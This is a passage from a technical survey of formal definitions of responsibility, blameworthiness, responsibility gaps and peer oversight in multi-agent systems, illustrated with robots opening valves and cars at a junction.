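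An agent can cause harm that it had no reason to expect. Chockler and Halpern therefore define an agent's degree of blame as its expected degree of responsibility, given what it believed before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and nobody knows which one. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

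Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blameworthiness by how much the agent thought its action raised the probability of harm. They compare the action x that the agent took with each alternative y:

(P(harm if x) − P(harm if y)) × (N − extra cost of y) / N

A negative difference in probability or a negative extra cost counts as zero. The agent's blameworthiness is the highest result across all alternatives. N must be greater than the cost of every action, and a larger N makes cost less of an excuse. We do not usually blame Bob for letting Tom die if Bob could have saved him only by giving up his own life.

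Suppose one open valve is enough, a opens its valve, and keeping it shut would have been no more burdensome. The two measures diverge as a becomes more confident that b will open its valve too.

| Probability a gives to b opening | Degree of blame | Blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.1 |

If each robot expects the other to open its valve, each is hardly blameworthy for a spill that they could easily have prevented together. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss this problem using the example of fishermen who deplete their fish stocks. Each fisherman expects the others to overfish and so has little individual blame, yet the group's degree of blameworthiness is close to 1.

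*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) extends the formula to groups by including the cost of coordination. Suppose both robots are certain to open their valves, but could agree to keep them shut at a cost of 2, with N set at 10. The pair then has blameworthiness 0.8. The paper divides this using the Shapley value, which is the average of what a member adds across all the orders in which the group's members could join. Neither robot could have prevented the spill alone, so the first to join adds 0 and the second adds 0.8, giving each a share of 0.4.

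If the robots had no way to coordinate, the pair's blameworthiness would be 0, but in group STIT the pair ought to prevent the spill even if its members cannot communicate. Friedenberg and Halpern assign a cost directly to each result of coordination because modelling the negotiations may be too difficult. Their definition allows each agent only one action, which excludes long plans.

The investigator must also decide whose beliefs to use when judging responsibility. A drunk driver may sincerely think that driving is safe, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow the investigator to use the beliefs the driver should have had. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) proposes a rival definition of responsibility in causal models, and argues that a definition suitable for AI systems should require only a minimal notion of agency.

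### Gaps and diffusion

Researchers who model interactions as games usually ask what an agent could have done, rather than measuring its contribution. Naumov and Tao (2023) distinguish two forms of responsibility. An agent is responsible for seeing to an outcome if it made the outcome unavoidable, and counterfactually responsible if it could have prevented the outcome. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) hold that an agent could have prevented an outcome only if it had an action that guaranteed prevention, whatever the other agents did.

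A responsibility gap exists when harm occurs and no single agent is responsible, and responsibility is diffused when more than one agent is responsible. The two forms give opposite results for two robots that both open their valves.

| | Responsible for seeing to the spill | Counterfactually responsible |
|---|---|---|
| one valve enough | both (diffusion) | neither (gap) |
| both valves needed | neither (gap) | both (diffusion) |

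If three robots open valves when only two are needed, both accounts leave a responsibility gap, although each robot has a degree of causal responsibility of 1/2.

Letting agents act in turn sometimes closes a responsibility gap. Jiang and Naumov describe a dance team that must present a woman and a man in the same colour. Ann, Bob and Charles each choose a red, white or blue costume. If they choose simultaneously, none of them can guarantee a match. If Ann chooses last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible for any failure. If she chooses first, either man can match her, so responsibility is diffused between them.

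When one open valve is enough to cause a spill, neither robot is counterfactually responsible, even if they act in turn and a opens its valve first. Robot a cannot guarantee that there will be no spill, because b might open its valve later, and once a has opened its valve, b cannot prevent the spill. Jiang and Naumov give an example with the same structure, in which clemency for a prisoner on death row requires the support of both a board and a governor. If the board refuses first, neither the board nor the governor is counterfactually responsible for the execution.

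They also determined how hard it is to check a procedure for gaps and diffusion when each agent acts once, in a fixed order, and a propositional formula describes which outcomes are acceptable. A procedure is free of gaps if, in every harmful course of events, some agent had an action that would have prevented harm whatever choices followed. This pattern of "every", "some" and "all" is typical of the class Π₃, and checking for gaps is Π₃-complete. Checking for diffusion is Π₂-complete, one level lower. Checking that a procedure is free of both is also only Π₂-complete, which is surprising because checking for gaps alone is Π₃-complete. If a designer instead writes out the whole tree of choices, a program can check for gaps in polynomial time, but the tree may be exponentially larger than the formula.

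### Responsibility for doing nothing

De Giacomo and colleagues define responsibility in linear temporal logic over finite traces, which describes runs that end. *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*, by Karimian, Khan and Lespérance, restates these definitions and extends them to groups. An agent is actively responsible if its strategy forces an avoidable outcome. It is passively responsible if it could have avoided the outcome by using another strategy while all other agents kept theirs.

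Passive responsibility is a weaker condition than Jiang and Naumov's counterfactual responsibility. Suppose three robots each control a valve, a spill occurs if at least two valves are open, and only robots a and b open theirs. Robot a is passively responsible because there would have been no spill if it alone had acted differently. But it could not have guaranteed that there would be no spill, as Jiang and Naumov's condition requires, because b and the third robot might both have opened their valves.

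Karimian and colleagues contrast passive responsibility with causal contribution. In their example, two killers each add half a lethal dose to a drink, a waiter serves it, and a guard who could have intervened does nothing.

| | Contributed causally | Passively responsible |
|---|---|---|
| the two killers | yes | yes |
| the waiter | yes | no, because a killer would have served the drink instead |
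| the guard | no | yes |

The guard did not contribute causally because, in their account, doing nothing is never a cause. In Halpern and Pearl's account it can be, because the guard's intervention is a variable with value 0, and changing it to 1 prevents the attempt. A designer who wants to hold a monitoring robot responsible for failing to act should therefore check whether a causal account counts omissions as causes.

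### Sharing control and sharing responsibility

Jiang and Naumov consider diffusion undesirable because it lets agents blame one another. Mohsen and Naumov use it as protection in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026). A procedure has k-oversight if, for every harmful outcome, at least k agents are counterfactually responsible, meaning that each had at some point a strategy that would have prevented harm. If k is 2, a single rogue agent cannot cause harm as long as the others use such a strategy whenever they have one. This protection is weaker if the agents run on the same model and tend to make the same mistakes.

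Mohsen and Naumov prove that if any division of control achieves k-oversight, then k agents are enough. Their algorithm works backwards from harm:

1. Level 0 contains every state from which harm is inevitable.
2. Level 1 adds the states from which a single move can lead to level 0, along with any states whose every move leads to a state already included.
3. The algorithm repeats this for higher levels.

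The level of the starting state is the highest k that any division of control can achieve. To achieve it, the designer gives agent 1 control of the states at level 1, agent 2 control of those at level 2, and so on. The calculation takes polynomial time when the graph of states is written out in full.

If one open valve is enough for a spill, the starting state is at level 1, because one wrong move makes harm inevitable, and reassigning control of the valves cannot produce two-oversight. If the engineer installs the valves in series, so that water must pass through both, the starting state is at level 2, and giving each valve to a different robot achieves two-oversight. The pipework therefore limits how much the robots can protect against one another's mistakes.

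Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, add chance. Two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction, and neither brakes. Had they braked, the first would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. For each group of cars, Mu and Najib calculate the probability of a crash if the group sticks to its actual strategy and everyone else does their best to prevent one:

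| Cars that stick to not braking | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| both | 1 |
| the first only | 0.6 |
| the second only | 0.2 |
| neither | 0.12 |

The Shapley value gives the first car a share of 0.64 and the second 0.24. The first has more responsibility because its brakes would have been more effective. The shares add up to 0.88, since a risk of 0.12 was unavoidable.

Shares of this kind always add up to the avoidable part of the risk, but degrees of responsibility may not. For example, when three robots open valves and two are needed, each robot has a share of 1/3 but a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

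Mu and Najib also incorrectly state that an agent's share never falls when a broader, avoidable outcome replaces a narrower one. If both robots open their valves, b has a share of 1/2 in the outcome "both valves are open", but none in the broader outcome "a's valve is open". The same example refutes their claims about adding up shares in different outcomes. "Both are open" and "only a's is open" cannot both happen. Robot a has shares of 1/2 and 0 in them, but a share of 1 in "one or the other happens". A designer should therefore calculate the share for the exact outcome that matters.

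Model checking their logic, which includes an operator for these shares, takes polynomial memory. Computing equilibria among agents that weigh responsibility against reward also takes polynomial memory, provided the agents' goals are to reach or avoid certain states.

### Can blame define a duty?

Canavotto distinguishes backward-looking responsibility, such as responsibility for a car accident, from forward-looking responsibility, such as having to submit a review by a deadline. A designer might hope to derive the second from the first by telling each robot to avoid becoming responsible for harm. Whether this works depends on the definition of responsibility.

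Suppose one open valve is enough for a spill and the two robots act simultaneously. Under Jiang and Naumov's definition, neither robot can be counterfactually responsible, so the instruction permits both to open their valves. Telling each robot not to see to a spill works here but fails when there are three robots and a spill requires two open valves, because no robot can then see to a spill alone.

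Passive responsibility is more useful. An agent can anticipate it before acting by checking whether the other agents could make choices under which its action would lead to harm and a different action would not. Karimian and colleagues prove that anticipated responsibility becomes actual if the agents carry out the strategies considered and the harm occurs. In all the valve cases, opening a valve risks passive responsibility and keeping it shut does not, so the instruction requires every robot to keep its valve shut.

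For a single simultaneous choice with outcomes that are either harmful or not, an action carries no risk of passive responsibility exactly when it is at least as good as every alternative in every background state. If such an action exists, the risk-free actions are the undominated ones, so an instruction to avoid this risk gives the same duties as the dominance ought. In the original corridor, no such action exists. If robot a goes, it may be responsible for a jam, and if it waits, it may be responsible for nobody getting through. The instruction is then impossible to follow, and the robots need a convention or a plan.

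Penalties based on shares of responsibility can reward robots for causing harm together. Suppose a robot gains 6 by opening its valve and receives a penalty of 10 times its share of responsibility for a spill. If it opens its valve alone, its share is 1 and it has a net loss of 4. If both robots open their valves, each has a share of 1/2 and a net gain of 1, and neither can do better by keeping its valve shut. Giving the full penalty of 10 to every robot that passes the NESS test removes this incentive, because a robot that opens its valve then has a net loss of 4 whatever the other robot does.
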